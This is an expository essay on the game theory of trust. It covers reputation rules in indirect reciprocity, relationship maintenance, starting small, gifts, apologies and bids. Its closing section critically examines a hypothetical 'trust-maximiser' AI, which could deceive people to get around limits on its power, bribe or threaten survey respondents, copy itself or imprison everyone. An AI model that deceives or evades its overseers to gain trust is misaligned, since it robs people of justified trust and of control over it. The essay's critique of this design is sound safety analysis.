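The rules agree about donors who meet good recipients, so they differ only in the last two columns. Suppose Ann has refused to help a good person, and everyone now thinks badly of her. Ben, the next donor she meets, refuses to help her because of her reputation.

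Under image scoring, Ben now has a bad reputation too. The next donor who meets Ben refuses him and also gets a bad reputation, so one refusal can set off a long chain of them. Simple standing stops the chain at Ann, because Ben keeps his good reputation whether he helps her or not. Stern judging also stops it, but Ben must refuse her to keep his good reputation. Under shunning, Ben loses his good reputation because he met Ann, whatever he does.

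Image scoring also gives Ben little reason to refuse Ann. He saves 1 by refusing her, but he loses 3 through his bad reputation when he next needs help from someone who knows about it. If he cares only about his own payoff, he should help her. People who help everyone therefore earn more than discriminators, who help good recipients and refuse bad ones. As discriminators become rarer, a bad reputation does less harm, and eventually people do better by helping nobody.

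In Jiang and colleagues' model, a population under image scoring can settle into a mixture of discriminators and people who help everyone. With b = 3, c = 1 and 2 per cent error rates, their formula gives a share of about 35 per cent discriminators. At that share, a player gains exactly as much from a good reputation as he gives up to keep it, so a player who never helps earns as much as everyone else. If the share of discriminators then falls by chance, the player who never helps earns more than the others.

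For people to keep discriminating when they all share the same opinions, helping must be worthwhile with a good recipient but not with a bad one. To express this, Murase and Hilbe multiply b by how much helping raises the donor's chance of a good reputation. The product must be greater than c if the recipient is good and less than c if the recipient is bad. With a good recipient, the product is 3 under all four rules, which is greater than c = 1. With a bad recipient, it is 3 under image scoring, 0 under simple standing and shunning, and −3 under stern judging, so only image scoring fails.

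Shunning passes this test but produces little cooperation. Anyone who meets a recipient with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, and only about half of the population ends up with a good one, even if mistakes are rare.

### The leading eight

In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for every rule of this kind that works. They allowed observers to consider the donor's previous reputation as well as the recipient's, which gives 256 possible assessment rules. They combined each with 16 ways of deciding whom to help. Of the 4,096 combinations, only eight produced a high level of cooperation and prevented any other way of acting from spreading. Researchers call these the leading eight, and they include simple standing and stern judging.

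All eight agree on five cases. In four of them the recipient is good, and the donor becomes good by helping or bad by refusing, whatever the donor's reputation was before. In the fifth, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. Under all eight, good donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

The rules can differ only on the three remaining cases: a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient. Each can count as good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight because, under both, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad.

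Mistakes do fairly little damage under the leading eight. A person who fails to help because her car broke down loses her good reputation, but she can regain it by helping the next good person she meets. The people who refuse her in the meantime keep their own reputations. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since worked out which rules are stable under several kinds of error, and their results include the leading eight. But like Ohtsuki and Iwasa, they assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each person.

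### When people disagree about a reputation

One misreading can damage two reputations even when everyone follows the rules, as an example from Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) shows. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all think well of one another. Ben helps Ann, but Cara misreads the situation and thinks he refused. When Ben next needs Cara's help, she refuses, which seems fair to her. Ann and Ben still think well of Ben, so they think Cara refused a good person for no reason, and they now think badly of her.

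In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues studied the leading eight strategies in populations whose members form their own opinions and sometimes misread what they see. Most of the eight were no longer stable. Even when one of them did evolve, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common. The team proposed better information and more agreement about reputations as a remedy. According to a news report on the study, *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), they already had some numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation.

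Fujimoto and Ohtsuki proposed a simpler rule instead of better information. They took the 16 assessment rules that use only the donor's action and the recipient's reputation, and checked whether a few people using one rule could invade a population using another. Simple standing could keep out all the others under a wide range of conditions, including b/c = 3 with a 10 per cent chance of misjudgement. When misjudgements are rare, its users nearly always help each other (about 98 per cent of the time at a 1 per cent error rate). Stern judging was never stable, however rare the errors.

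The difference arises when two observers disagree about a recipient. Under simple standing, both approve of a donor who helps him, so their disagreement doesn't carry over to that donor. Under stern judging, one approves of the donor and the other disapproves, whether the donor helps or refuses. Each disagreement about a recipient therefore leads to a disagreement about the donor, and new mistakes add more. In the long run, each person has a good reputation with about half of the observers, even if he has never helped anyone.

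Hilbe and colleagues had found that simple standing failed too, but they simulated how strategies spread in a population where chance plays a part. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether an established rule can resist a rare invader. A rule that can do so may still have difficulty becoming established.

Murase and Hilbe's results are also less favourable to simple standing at b = 3. They find that when errors are rare, b must be less than twice c for simple standing to keep out a rival who always helps everyone. With rare errors, about half of all bad opinions are misreadings that nobody else shares. So when a donor thinks badly of a recipient, there is about an even chance that an observer thinks well of him and will condemn her for refusing. By refusing, she saves 1 but loses an average of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 in later help, so she would do better to help him. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's analysis, the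 most generous rivals try to think well of everyone but still misjudge people, and so sometimes refuse to help. This probably explains why simple standing could keep them out at b = 3.

### Ways to restore agreement

Murase and Hilbe prove more generally that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent. Suppose Ann's opinion of Ben gives her no information about what Cara thinks of him. If Ann helps some people and refuses others, her choices look random to Cara, so Ann gains nothing by choosing whom to help. She does at least as well by helping everyone, if a good reputation is valuable enough, or by helping no one.

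Their remedy is for opinions to become more alike, which can happen when several people witness the same event, when they gossip, or when an institution keeps a record. Even stern judging can then be stable. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 2 per cent error rate, their formula implies that this requires gossip to remove only about 18 per cent of the disagreement that independent opinions would produce. At that level, people would help each other only about 60 per cent of the time, but if gossip removed 63 per cent of the disagreement, they would do so about 94 per cent of the time.

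In this model, people gossip by copying one another's opinions, so nobody lies. Murase and Hilbe also test only rivals who act differently, not rivals who judge people by a different rule. They suggest that the need for agreement may limit the size of cooperative groups, because opinions converge more easily in small ones. A public record could make that limit much larger.

Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, propose a remedy in which each person observes several of another's actions before judging him, and tolerates some bad ones. They found that private opinions formed this way can agree well enough to maintain cooperation without gossip or institutions, even if people in the same population use different rules.

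Tolerance helps observers agree about people who behave well. Suppose observers misread one action in ten. If they judge people on a single action, 10 per cent of observers will think badly of someone who always behaves well. If they look at two actions and think badly of a person only when both seem bad, this falls to 1 per cent. The chance that two observers agree about a well-behaved person then rises from 82 to 98 per cent.

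This leniency also benefits people who always behave badly, since 19 per cent of observers will now think well of them, compared with 10 per cent before. But the incentive to behave well is unchanged, because the difference between the shares of observers who think well of people who always behave well and of people who always behave badly is the same with one observation (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8) as with two (0.99 − 0.19 = 0.8). In a population where most people behave well, the second observation prevents many unfair refusals.

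In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replace the labels "good" and "bad" with a numerical score. A person with a high score can then keep a good reputation even if others occasionally misread their behaviour.

### Groups, shared resources and consistent judgement

A donor in these models meets one recipient, but many favours benefit a whole group. In Wei, Wang and colleagues' *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), three people each decide whether to put 1 unit into a common pool, which is multiplied by some factor and shared equally among them. If the factor is 2, each contribution returns 2/3 to every member, so a contributor loses 1/3 overall and gives each of the other two 2/3.

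Wei and colleagues found 128 combinations of rule and behaviour that sustain high cooperation even when the pool barely grows. In all of them, people contribute when both partners are good, and a good person may withhold her contribution when exactly one partner is bad. This is harsh on the good partner, who loses 2/3 because of the bad partner's reputation.

But a more lenient rule, under which people withhold contributions only when both their partners have bad reputations, would seldom punish anyone. If 5 per cent of people have bad reputations, a bad person will have two good partners in about 90 per cent of his groups. Each of those partners sees one good person and one bad one, so both would contribute, and he could exploit them.

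Groups also make it harder to recover from a widespread loss of reputation. In pairs, Ohtsuki and Iwasa's rules lead to the same long-run share of good reputations from any starting point. In groups, for 12 of Wei and colleagues' 128 combinations, a population with too few members in good standing can get stuck with almost everyone thinking badly of everyone else. Under these rules, someone with a bad reputation can regain a good one only in the company of people with good reputations, who are by then rare. The problem arises when observers mistake good conduct for bad much more often than the reverse. Wei and colleagues recommend giving people a fair chance to recover their standing and limiting false accusations.

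Jiang and colleagues study a different complication, in which people's actions change the resources they depend on. When fish are plentiful, for instance, a boat gains by taking more than its share, and the game resembles the donation game. When stocks are nearly exhausted, overfishing hurts the boat that does it, so the boat does better by holding back.

If the resource always remains plentiful, a population using stern judging ends up all discriminators or all defectors, depending on how many of each it starts with. When players' actions affect the resource, defectors deplete it until defection is no longer advantageous, and discriminators can then take over. With b = 3 and a resource that recovers whenever more than a quarter of actions are cooperative, discriminators took over from every starting point. Under image scoring, defectors could still win. When groups using different rules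 competed, stern judging generally did best.

This success depends on group members agreeing in their judgements. In Jiang and colleagues' model, one observer watches each action and everyone in her group adopts her verdict, so members of the same group never have the disagreements that made stern judging fail in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's analysis.

The same assumption matters for Peña, Garcia and Handfield's *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026), the largest search of this kind so far. They tested 1,048,576 combinations of conduct and judgement in every type of two-player dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the best total payoff. These include the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and stag hunts. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice. Observers could take into account both players' actions and reputations.

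A group of 1,024 combinations was clearly more stable than the rest and also highly cooperative. In all of them, good players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, and observers approve of exactly what they would do themselves. Peña and colleagues call such judgement consistent. Simple standing isn't consistent, because its users refuse to help bad recipients but still approve of people who do. A person who helps everyone then looks as good as they do, and in stag hunts such people can take over.

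Only two of the leading eight are consistent. One is stern judging, and the other is the same except that people with bad reputations have to make amends by cooperating with whoever they meet. Peña and colleagues call this behaviour contrite. They prove that if people always act as they intend and mistaken judgements are very rare, contrite behaviour with consistent judgement is the only highly cooperative combination that is stable in all of these dilemmas.

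Contrition makes a difference in Chicken. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, a lone cooperator gets 2, a lone defector gets 3.5 and two defectors get 0 each. When two bad players meet under stern judging, both defect and regain their good reputations, so each gets 0 now and 3 in the next round. A contrite player who cooperates instead gets 2 now. Observers disapprove, so her next partner defects against her, but she cooperates again and gets another 2. She earns 4 over the two rounds instead of 3, so contrite players can invade.

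All of the leading eight remain stable in every prisoner's dilemma that Peña and colleagues consider, so the case against the other six depends on people applying one rule to several kinds of game and agreeing on everyone's reputation. Consistency requires observers to condemn a good person who helps a bad one, and under stern judging this causes trouble when people disagree about who is bad. Peña and colleagues leave such disagreement for future work. For now, consistent judgement looks most promising where there is a reliable public record, while simple standing may suit people who must rely on their own impressions.

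### Evidence from people

People seem to reward those who help others. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) cites 16 studies in support. In one of the earliest, by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski (2000), 79 students in eight groups took turns as donor and recipient. A donor could pay 1 or 2 Swiss francs to give the recipient 4, and could see how the recipient had treated others. Students knew that they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed. Those who had been more generous to others received help more often.

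This result fits image scoring, but it also fits the other rules, because a generous person usually has a good reputation under all of them. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter has to test whether people excuse a refusal to help someone who had behaved badly. People can do this only if they also know something about how that person had behaved.

Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels varied this information in an experiment published in 2005. Giving someone $1.25 cost the donor either 25 or 75 cents, so c/b was 0.2 or 0.6. Some people helped even when they knew nothing about the recipient, but far fewer did at the higher cost. Telling donors what the recipient had done in his last turn as donor increased cooperation when the cost was high. Telling them about the reputation of the person the recipient had faced increased it further at both costs. People therefore seem to use the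 information that separates simple standing and stern judging from image scoring, but the increase doesn't show which of these two rules they followed.

In a 2013 field study, Erez Yoeli, Moshe Hoffman, David Rand and Nowak tested the effect of being seen to cooperate. They worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted residents to let it turn down their air conditioners during peak demand, which helps to prevent blackouts for everyone. Residents could sign up on sheets posted in shared areas of their housing complexes. Some sheets asked for names and flat numbers, which neighbours could read, and others asked only for a code. Among 2,413 residents, the sheets that asked for names tripled participation. This effect was more than four times that of the $25 the company had previously offered.

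Visibility had a larger effect on owners than on renters, who are likely to move away sooner. This is what one would expect if people sign up partly to protect future dealings with their neighbours. But owners may also care more about what their neighbours think of them, even if they never expect to need a favour. Bénabou and Tirole's model allows either motive. The experiment gives little information about assessment rules, because residents were helping everyone and had no bad recipient to refuse.

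### An agent that values good standing

An agent whose utility rises with its good standing would help in some cases where a self-interested agent would not, but its conduct would depend heavily on the assessment rule. Suppose a donor values a good reputation for its own sake at λ = 4 and will never need help again, so reputation brings her no later payoff. Helping lowers her payoff by 1. One observer is watching, and he thinks well of the recipient with probability p. The donor helps if λ times the resulting increase in her chance of good standing is at least 1.

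| Assessment rule | How much helping raises her chance of good standing | She helps if |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | Always |
| Simple standing | p | p is at least 0.25 |
| Stern judging | 2p − 1 | p is at least 0.625 |
| Shunning | p | p is at least 0.25 |

Under every rule, the donor helps if she is certain that the observer thinks the recipient is good, which a self-interested donor in her position would not do. If she thinks there is an even chance that the observer thinks the recipient is good, she helps under simple standing and refuses under stern judging.

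The largest differences arise when the observer is certain to think badly of the recipient. Under image scoring, the donor helps even a man who has never helped anyone, and so rewards his selfishness. Under simple standing, she refuses him and keeps both her money and her good standing. Under shunning, she loses her standing whatever she does, so she refuses and keeps the 1.

Under stern judging, she refuses him even if she would like to help. Suppose the recipient is her brother, and helping him is worth 4 to her, or 3 after subtracting the cost. Refusing him gives her a good reputation worth 4, so she refuses. A stronger preference for a good reputation makes her less kind in this case.

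She may also seek out people to refuse. If she has lost her good reputation, she can regain it under simple standing or stern judging by refusing to help someone whom everyone considers bad, which requires no sacrifice from her and helps nobody. This does not work under the contrite rule that Peña and colleagues favour, because a person in bad standing has to cooperate to regain good standing.

The donor's own opinion of the recipient affects her decision only as a clue to what the observer thinks. Under stern judging, she refuses to help her brother even if she knows the accusations against him are false but can't prove it to anyone else. A donor who cared about deserving her good reputation would have a reason to help him anyway.

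## Effort spent on keeping a relationship going

In the repeated games so far, honest partners could not change their chance of meeting again, but real partners can. For example, a supplier visits a customer twice a year even when there is nothing to sign, and people phone a friend after an argument. Relationship-maintaining effort is action taken, at some sacrifice, to keep a cooperative relationship going. Self-interested agents have a reason to make this effort, but they tend to make too little. A trust term increases it, sometimes by far too much.

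### How much effort is worth making

Suppose the second player always honours the first player's trust, so each of them gets 2 more per round than they would without the relationship. The relationship can still end because people move away or lose touch. If the second player makes effort e to keep it going, which lowers his payoff by k(e), it survives to the next round with probability s(e). Here δ measures only his patience, because s(e) already accounts for the chance that the relationship ends.

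Let D be his total gain, counted from the start of a round, from being in the relationship instead of out of it. A little more effort costs him k'(e) per unit and raises the chance of survival by s'(e) per unit. If the relationship survives, he is better off by D from the next round, which is worth δD now. He should therefore add effort until

k'(e) = δ × s'(e) × D.

In each round he gains 2, pays k(e), and has a chance s(e) of being in the same position a round later. This means that D = 2 − k(e) + δ × s(e) × D, or

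D = (2 − k(e))/(1 − δ × s(e)).

This formula does not include the first player's gain of 2 a round, so a self-interested second player ignores it. Replacing his 2 with their combined 4 gives the effort that is best for the two of them together. If his utility has a trust term worth λ for each round of trust, his 2 becomes 2 + λ, so he makes the jointly best effort when λ = 2.

The table uses invented costs for illustration. In it, δ = 0.9 and the relationship has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each round without effort. Raising that chance by 5 percentage points costs 0.2 a round, 10 points cost 0.8 and 15 points cost 1.8 (the square of the number of points, divided by 125). The last three columns show total discounted gains compared with having no relationship, rounded and excluding his pleasure in being trusted.

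| | Cost of effort per round | Chance of surviving each round | His gain | Her gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 80% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| λ = 0 | 0.15 | 84% | 7.7 | 8.3 | 16.0 |
| λ = 2 | 0.72 | 89% | 6.6 | 10.3 | 16.9 |
| λ = 4 | 2.14 | 96% | −1.0 | 15.1 | 14.0 |

With λ = 4, he spends 2.14 a round to protect a relationship that brings him 2. He would have more money without the relationship, and the two players together would do better if he made no effort. He is appeasing the first player, who has no reason to complain.

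The result depends on the strong assumptions that only the second player can make an effort, that neither player ever finds a new partner, and that the first player can't reward or punish him for how hard he tries. If she could threaten to leave unless he did more, even a selfish second player might make the jointly best effort, since he would still gain 6.6 by staying. Also, λ = 2 is the right size only because she gains 2 a round. If she gained 0.5, a second player who gave her payoff the same weight as his own would cut back his effort, but one who simply enjoys her trust would not.

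A trust term can also keep an agent with a bad partner. Suppose the first player becomes more demanding, so the second player's payoff from an honest round falls from 3. If his only alternative is to be alone and get 1, he leaves once his payoff falls below 1 with λ = 0, but only once it falls below −3 with λ = 4. The effect is much weaker if he can find someone else, because leaving then loses him the trust term only for the rounds before the new partner trusts him. If that takes two rounds alone, he leaves once his payoff falls below 2.62 with λ = 0, and below 1.86 with λ = 4.

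### Partners who cheat and move on

Being able to find a new partner creates a worse problem. If nobody passes on information about past conduct, a second player can betray one partner, leave, and start again with another. The first partner's threat never to trust him again doesn't deter him, because he leaves anyway. He gets 5 every round this way, while an honest player gets 3.

Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, study strangers who know nothing of each other's history and choose whether to stay together. Some are myopic and always cheat. In equilibrium, partners first test each other at a low level of cooperation, then cooperate fully if both pass. The presence of myopic people helps sustain cooperation among patient ones. It makes everyone careful with new partners, which deters patient people from cheating and leaving because they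 would have to start again at a low level of cooperation.

### Starting small and raising the stakes

Starting with small stakes also limits what a cheat can take. Suppose honest second players have δ = 0.9 and cheats have δ = 0.4, which makes cheats too impatient to honour trust at constant stakes. If the first player begins at a tenth of the usual stakes, she risks only 0.1, and a cheat can gain 0.4 more than if she had not trusted him.

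She can't raise the stakes too quickly, because a cheat would wait for higher stakes before betraying her. If the stakes are a this round and a' in the next, betraying her now gains him 4a, while waiting one round gains him 2a + 0.4 × 4a'. Waiting is better for him if a' is more than 1.25 times a. If she raises the stakes by 20 per cent a round, cheats betray her at once, and an honest partner reaches full stakes in the fourteenth round.

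With her own δ at 0.9, an honest partner is worth 9.4 to her under this cautious schedule, compared with 20 if she trusts him fully from the start. But the cautious schedule is worth trying even if only one second player in 95 is honest, while full trust requires one in 21. The cautious schedule is the better choice for her only if fewer than about 8 per cent are honest.

It also has a flaw. If cheats betray the first player in the first round, anyone who doesn't must be honest, so she will want to jump to full stakes in the second. A cheat who expects this will behave well in the first round. In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) address this problem by looking for equilibria in which the first player never wants to skip ahead or go back a step, and second players differ in how much they stand to gain from betrayal.

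In these equilibria, the stakes rise gradually and the most tempted players betray first. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, 38 per cent of players are good types, and betrayal is worth between 11.5 and 30 times one round's cooperation to the bad types. By their formula, the stakes can grow by nearly 7 per cent a round while the most tempted bad types are being exposed, but by only about 1 per cent once the least tempted are left. A player with more to gain from betrayal loses more by waiting, so the stakes must rise faster to make him wait.

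Hua and Watson show that cooperation with good types is possible this way, however rare those types are. Joel Watson's earlier *Starting Small and Commitment* reaches the same conclusion for partners who are each unsure of the other. The types separate quickly in its best equilibria, but more slowly under a strong requirement that partners have no wish to renegotiate. In 1998 the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a related strategy for animals, in which an animal invests a little in a partner at first and more each time the partner matches it.

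People seem to learn for themselves to start a relationship with smaller stakes. Andreoni, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *Starting Small*, had students play two prisoner's dilemmas in a row with the same partner before moving on to a new one. Each student proposed how to divide a fixed total stake between the two games, and the computer picked one of the pair's proposals. Joint earnings were highest with about 40 per cent of the stakes in the first game, close to the one third that an earlier experiment had found best. Students moved towards this division with practice.

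They also cooperated more at such a division when they had chosen it than when the experimenters had set it at random. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that proposing a sensible division may signal an intention to cooperate, though they leave the question open. In their model, the first game also should not be too small, because everyone cooperates when little is at stake, so nobody learns anything from it.

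A trust term makes small stakes less informative in the same way. Suppose a second player with δ = 0.4 gets λ = 0.5 for each round of trust, whatever the stakes. He will honour the first player's trust if the stakes stay at or below half their usual size, and betray her if they settle above that. She therefore can't predict from his perfect record on small favours what he will do with a large one.

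A small first project sometimes tests ability rather than honesty. In *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, Rauch and Watson (1999) model buyers who place a trial order with a firm in a developing country to find out whether it can fill a large one. A well-meaning supplier can fail this test, and enjoying the buyer's trust won't help it pass.

### Gifts

A partner can also give something up at the start of a relationship. *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation* (Carmichael and Macleod, 1997) shows in an evolutionary model that a custom of giving gifts to new partners can lead to trust and cooperation.

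The running game shows why this can work. Suppose the second player can always find a new partner but must give each one a gift that costs him g. If he betrays his current partner, he gains 2 now but has to buy another gift next round. He stays honest if δg ≥ 2, so with δ = 0.9 the gift must cost at least 2.22. The gift deters betrayal because a serial cheat has to keep buying new ones, while an honest player buys only one. It can cost as much as 20 before an honest player would prefer to stay alone.

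Carmichael and Macleod's model predicts that good gifts may have little practical use, although the custom of exchanging them is useful because it deters cheating. If new partners exchange gifts worth half of what they cost, each gets half of his outlay back, and the gift has to cost 4.44 to deter cheating. If gifts were worth their full price, exchanging them would cost nothing and so would not deter cheating. Cut flowers therefore work better than cash.

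In this example, everyone needs only patience, not a trust term in their utility function. Bergstrom et al. (2008), in *Building trust by wasting time*, make a similar point about commerce. They accept that most people care about fairness and trustworthiness, but warn against concluding that modern trade would be impossible without these values.

### Rewards that no court can enforce

Partners in an ongoing relationship often give each other rewards that they have promised but could withhold. An employer might promise a bonus for good work when no court could judge whether the work was good. Economists call such an arrangement a relational contract, and Jonathan Levin published the standard analysis in 2003.

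The employer will pay the bonus if it costs her no more than she would lose if the relationship ended. If the relationship is worth 2 a round to her and δ = 0.9, she would lose 18, so she can credibly promise a bonus of up to 18. Levin showed that the limit depends on the combined gains of both sides, because they can adjust the fixed wage to move gains from one to the other. If the relationship is worth 4 a round to the two of them together, the largest credible bonus is 36.

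This gives an employer another reason to spend money on the relationship. Halac finds that a principal who can invest before such a contract begins does so partly to strengthen its incentives. For instance, if training raises the employer's own gain from 2 to 3 a round, she can credibly promise 27 instead of 18 without changing the wage. Halac also finds that when the other side can't observe the returns on the investment, the employer can more easily keep them for herself, but they do less to make her promises believable.

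Valuing being trusted would have a similar effect. An employer with λ = 2 loses 4 a round when her staff stop believing her, so she could promise 36 out of her own gains. But her staff would have to know her λ, which is much harder to see than a new training centre.

### Apology and repair

An apology has to persuade someone that a bad result was bad luck, or at least won't happen again. If apologising is free, honest and dishonest partners will both do it, so an apology won't help tell them apart. Benjamin Ho's model treats an apology as a costly signal. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) applies this model to firms. A firm apologises if the cost is less than the profit from a customer multiplied by the increase in the chance that she stays.

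An apology separates good firms from bad ones if good firms find it cheaper to apologise, gain more from keeping the customer, or fail in different circumstances. Halperin and colleagues think the difference in gains matters most for repeat customers, who will eventually find out what a bad firm is like.

In the running game, suppose a parcel has gone missing and the first player will leave unless the second apologises. Keeping her is worth 18 to an honest second player with δ = 0.9, but only 1.6 to a cheat with δ = 0.4, who expects only to betray her in the next round. An apology that costs between 1.6 and 18 is therefore worthwhile only for the honest player. With λ = 4, the honest player would pay as much as 54, three times what he stands to lose in money.

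Costly apologies worked better than less costly ones in laboratory studies that Halperin and colleagues cite, including one by Yohsuke Ohtsubo, Esuka Watanabe and others. Halperin and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 on 1.5 million Uber customers in six large American markets. Each customer had just taken a ride that was among the latest 5 per cent in their city, generally at least 10 to 15 minutes later than Uber had estimated. The researchers estimate that such a ride reduces a customer's later spending by 5 to 10 per cent.

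An hour after the ride, Uber sent some of these customers an email with an apology, a $5 coupon or both. The apology was either a basic one, one that admitted a poor estimate, or one that promised to do better. The table gives average spending after subtracting any discounts.

| | Spending over the next 7 days | Took another trip |
|---|---|---|
| No email | $45.42 | 67.4% |
| Coupon only | $45.74 | 68.0% |
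| Apology only | $45.75 | 67.2% |
| Apology and coupon | $45.65 | 67.9% |

These averages are all within 33 cents of each other. After adjusting for customers' past use, city and the time of the ride, Halperin and colleagues found that the coupon raised spending by about 1.5 per cent in the first week, whether sent alone or with the basic apology. Messages without a coupon had no reliable effect. Over 84 days, customers who received a promise to do better and no coupon took about 1 per cent fewer trips than those who received nothing. The coupon recovered only a small part of the original loss.

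It's hard to be sure that the coupon worked as an apology, since people also like discounts. Halperin and colleagues compared it with $5 coupons that Uber sent at random times, which reduced spending net of discounts by 8.3 per cent. But customers could use the random coupon several times in a week and the apology coupon only once, so larger discounts may explain part of the difference. A separate experiment at Via, another ride company, supports the apology explanation better, because a $5 coupon raised spending after a bad ride but not at a random time.

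The weak effect of words may also be specific to this setting, where only about 30 per cent of customers opened the emails. Johannes Abeler and colleagues found that, on an auction website, a plain apology got more customers to withdraw a bad rating than an offer of money did. But withdrawing a rating takes the customer almost no effort, and the money may have looked like a bribe because the seller offered it in exchange for the withdrawal.

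Uber's apologies for late rides became counterproductive when repeated. The first apology with a coupon raised spending by about 2 per cent in the short term. When customers had a second or third late ride, Uber apologised again to a random half of them. A second apology made no significant difference compared with no new message. After a third late ride, customers who received a third apology with a coupon spent significantly less than those who had received only two, and they took fewer trips.

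Halperin and colleagues' explanation is that an apology implies a promise. A customer who accepts it expects better service and holds the next failure against the firm more than she would have otherwise. An agent that apologises mainly because it can't bear to lose someone's trust is likely to make the mistake of apologising even when it can't prevent the next failure.

Sometimes both sides want to make up but neither will go first. *Iterated Trust Kickstarters*, an online essay, suggests that each agree to apologise on condition that the other does. This should work if both want to be friends again and only fear being the one who gives way. But the condition removes most of the risk of apologising, which makes the apology much weaker evidence of sincerity. The arrangement is therefore better suited to two people who already think well of each other's motives than to a customer who suspects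 fraud.

### Bids and boundaries

In *Trust develops gradually via making bids and setting boundaries*, Ngo (2023) informally describes how friends and partners build trust, then applies the same ideas to conflicts within one person. He takes the idea of a bid from the psychologist John Gottman. A bid is anything that invites a response that would bring two people closer, such as mentioning that your birthday is coming up. Setting a boundary means turning down a bid you would resent having accepted, and making this clear. Ngo thinks trust usually grows through many small exchanges rather than grand gestures.

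Models of starting small partly support using small bids to build trust. A bid risks little, and a good response makes a larger bid reasonable. But small exchanges won't expose someone who is waiting to cheat in a large one, and models of gifts and apologies show that a single gesture involving a large sacrifice can be informative because a cheat wouldn't make it.

Ngo also notes that people make their bids ambiguous because a rejected hint hurts less than a rejected request, and that the other person may then miss the hint. This makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose there is an even chance that a friend cares about you, and that he would notice and respond to a hint 60 per cent of the time if he cares and never respond if he doesn't. If he doesn't respond, there is still a 29 per cent chance that he cares, whereas a direct request would have told you whether he does.

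His argument for boundaries is less obvious, because in most of the games above, refusing to help is defection. It makes more sense if the cost of helping varies. In the donation game with b = 3, suppose helping costs 1 in four cases out of five and 5 in the remaining case. Two friends who always help each other gain an average of 1.2 per request. If they refuse the requests that cost 5, they gain an average of 1.6. A friend with a large λ may accept every request anyway, for the same reason that he puts too much effort into keeping the relationship.

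Ngo adds that trust is fragile when it rests on accepting every bid, because a single refusal feels like a disaster. This also holds up fairly well. If you believe that good friends never refuse a request, you will conclude from one refusal that your friend isn't a good one. If you instead believe that good friends refuse one request in five and bad ones refuse four in five, a refusal lowers your confidence that he is a good friend from 90 per cent to 69, and later favours will restore it.

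Ngo's account leaves out that the person asking usually can't see how burdensome a favour would be. A selfish friend can claim that every request is too much, just as a dishonest seller can blame the post. The only check is how often he refuses. If one request in five is too much to ask, a friend who turns down half of them is probably being selfish rather than setting boundaries.

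## When trust is easier to win by deception or display

The central weakness of rewarding an agent for being trusted is that the agent can keep people's good opinion without earning it. A selfish friend, for example, may do this by claiming that every favour is too much to ask. A conduct reward is given only for honest acts, but a reward for other people's acts of trust, or for their beliefs, is given for whatever produces them. That includes honesty, but also lying, flattery, hiding mistakes and avoiding honest acts that might look dishonest.

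### A machine that maximises trust

Participants in the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, considered what would happen if an artificial general intelligence (an AI system that roughly matches or exceeds people at most tasks) had the sole goal to "maximize the total expected trust in it by human adults". They call this system a trust-maximiser.

People will want to limit the power of such a system, and deceiving them will often be the easiest way around the limits. Proponents of the trust-maximiser accept that it could also win trust by lying, but argue that it might still choose honesty because trust is slow to gain and one exposed lie can destroy it at once. Scammers and politicians can ignore this risk if they need people's trust only until they have the money or have won the election, but a trust-maximiser never stops needing trust.

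The proponents think an honest trust-maximiser might even fight disinformation and strengthen law enforcement, since its honesty would be more valuable in a world where people catch liars. But they do not claim it would be safe, and they list several gaps.

They have no definition of trust that a machine could use. Surveys and behaviour often give conflicting measures, and a system rewarded for survey answers could bribe or threaten people to answer favourably. The word "it" in the goal is also unclear, because the system might copy itself. Tying the goal to a brand would let the system buy products that people already trust and put its brand on them.

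The weight on future trust is also hard to set. If it is low, quick lies become attractive. If it is very high, the system might imprison everyone now to prevent wars, expecting later generations to be grateful. A dishonest rival might also gain trust faster and use it to get ahead. A clever enough system might tell lies that nobody could ever uncover.

The proponents suggest, as one fix, adding "while always being honest" to the goal. This would help if someone could define honesty precisely enough for a machine to follow. But the machine's honesty would then come mainly from the added rule and much less from its desire for trust.

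### Objections to the trust-maximiser

Critics replied that the system would game any measure of trust once it was confident of success. The proponents answered that an honest strategy excludes such tricks because they undermine justified trust in the long run. This assumes the system has already chosen an honest strategy, which is what the argument was supposed to show. The proponents later agreed they had left out the "hard part", a definition that resists gaming, because they had no solution.

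Another critic doubted that exposed lies destroy trust, since people often keep supporting a leader after they learn that he lied. The proponents distinguish believing what a leader says from trusting that he is on your side, and think his supporters would feel betrayed if he acted against their interests. The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens their case. If the second kind of trust counts towards the system's goal, an exposed lie may have little effect on the total. Counting it also gives the system a reason to take sides. The proponents hope the system would instead reconcile opposing groups by removing the fears that divide them, but they don't explain how.

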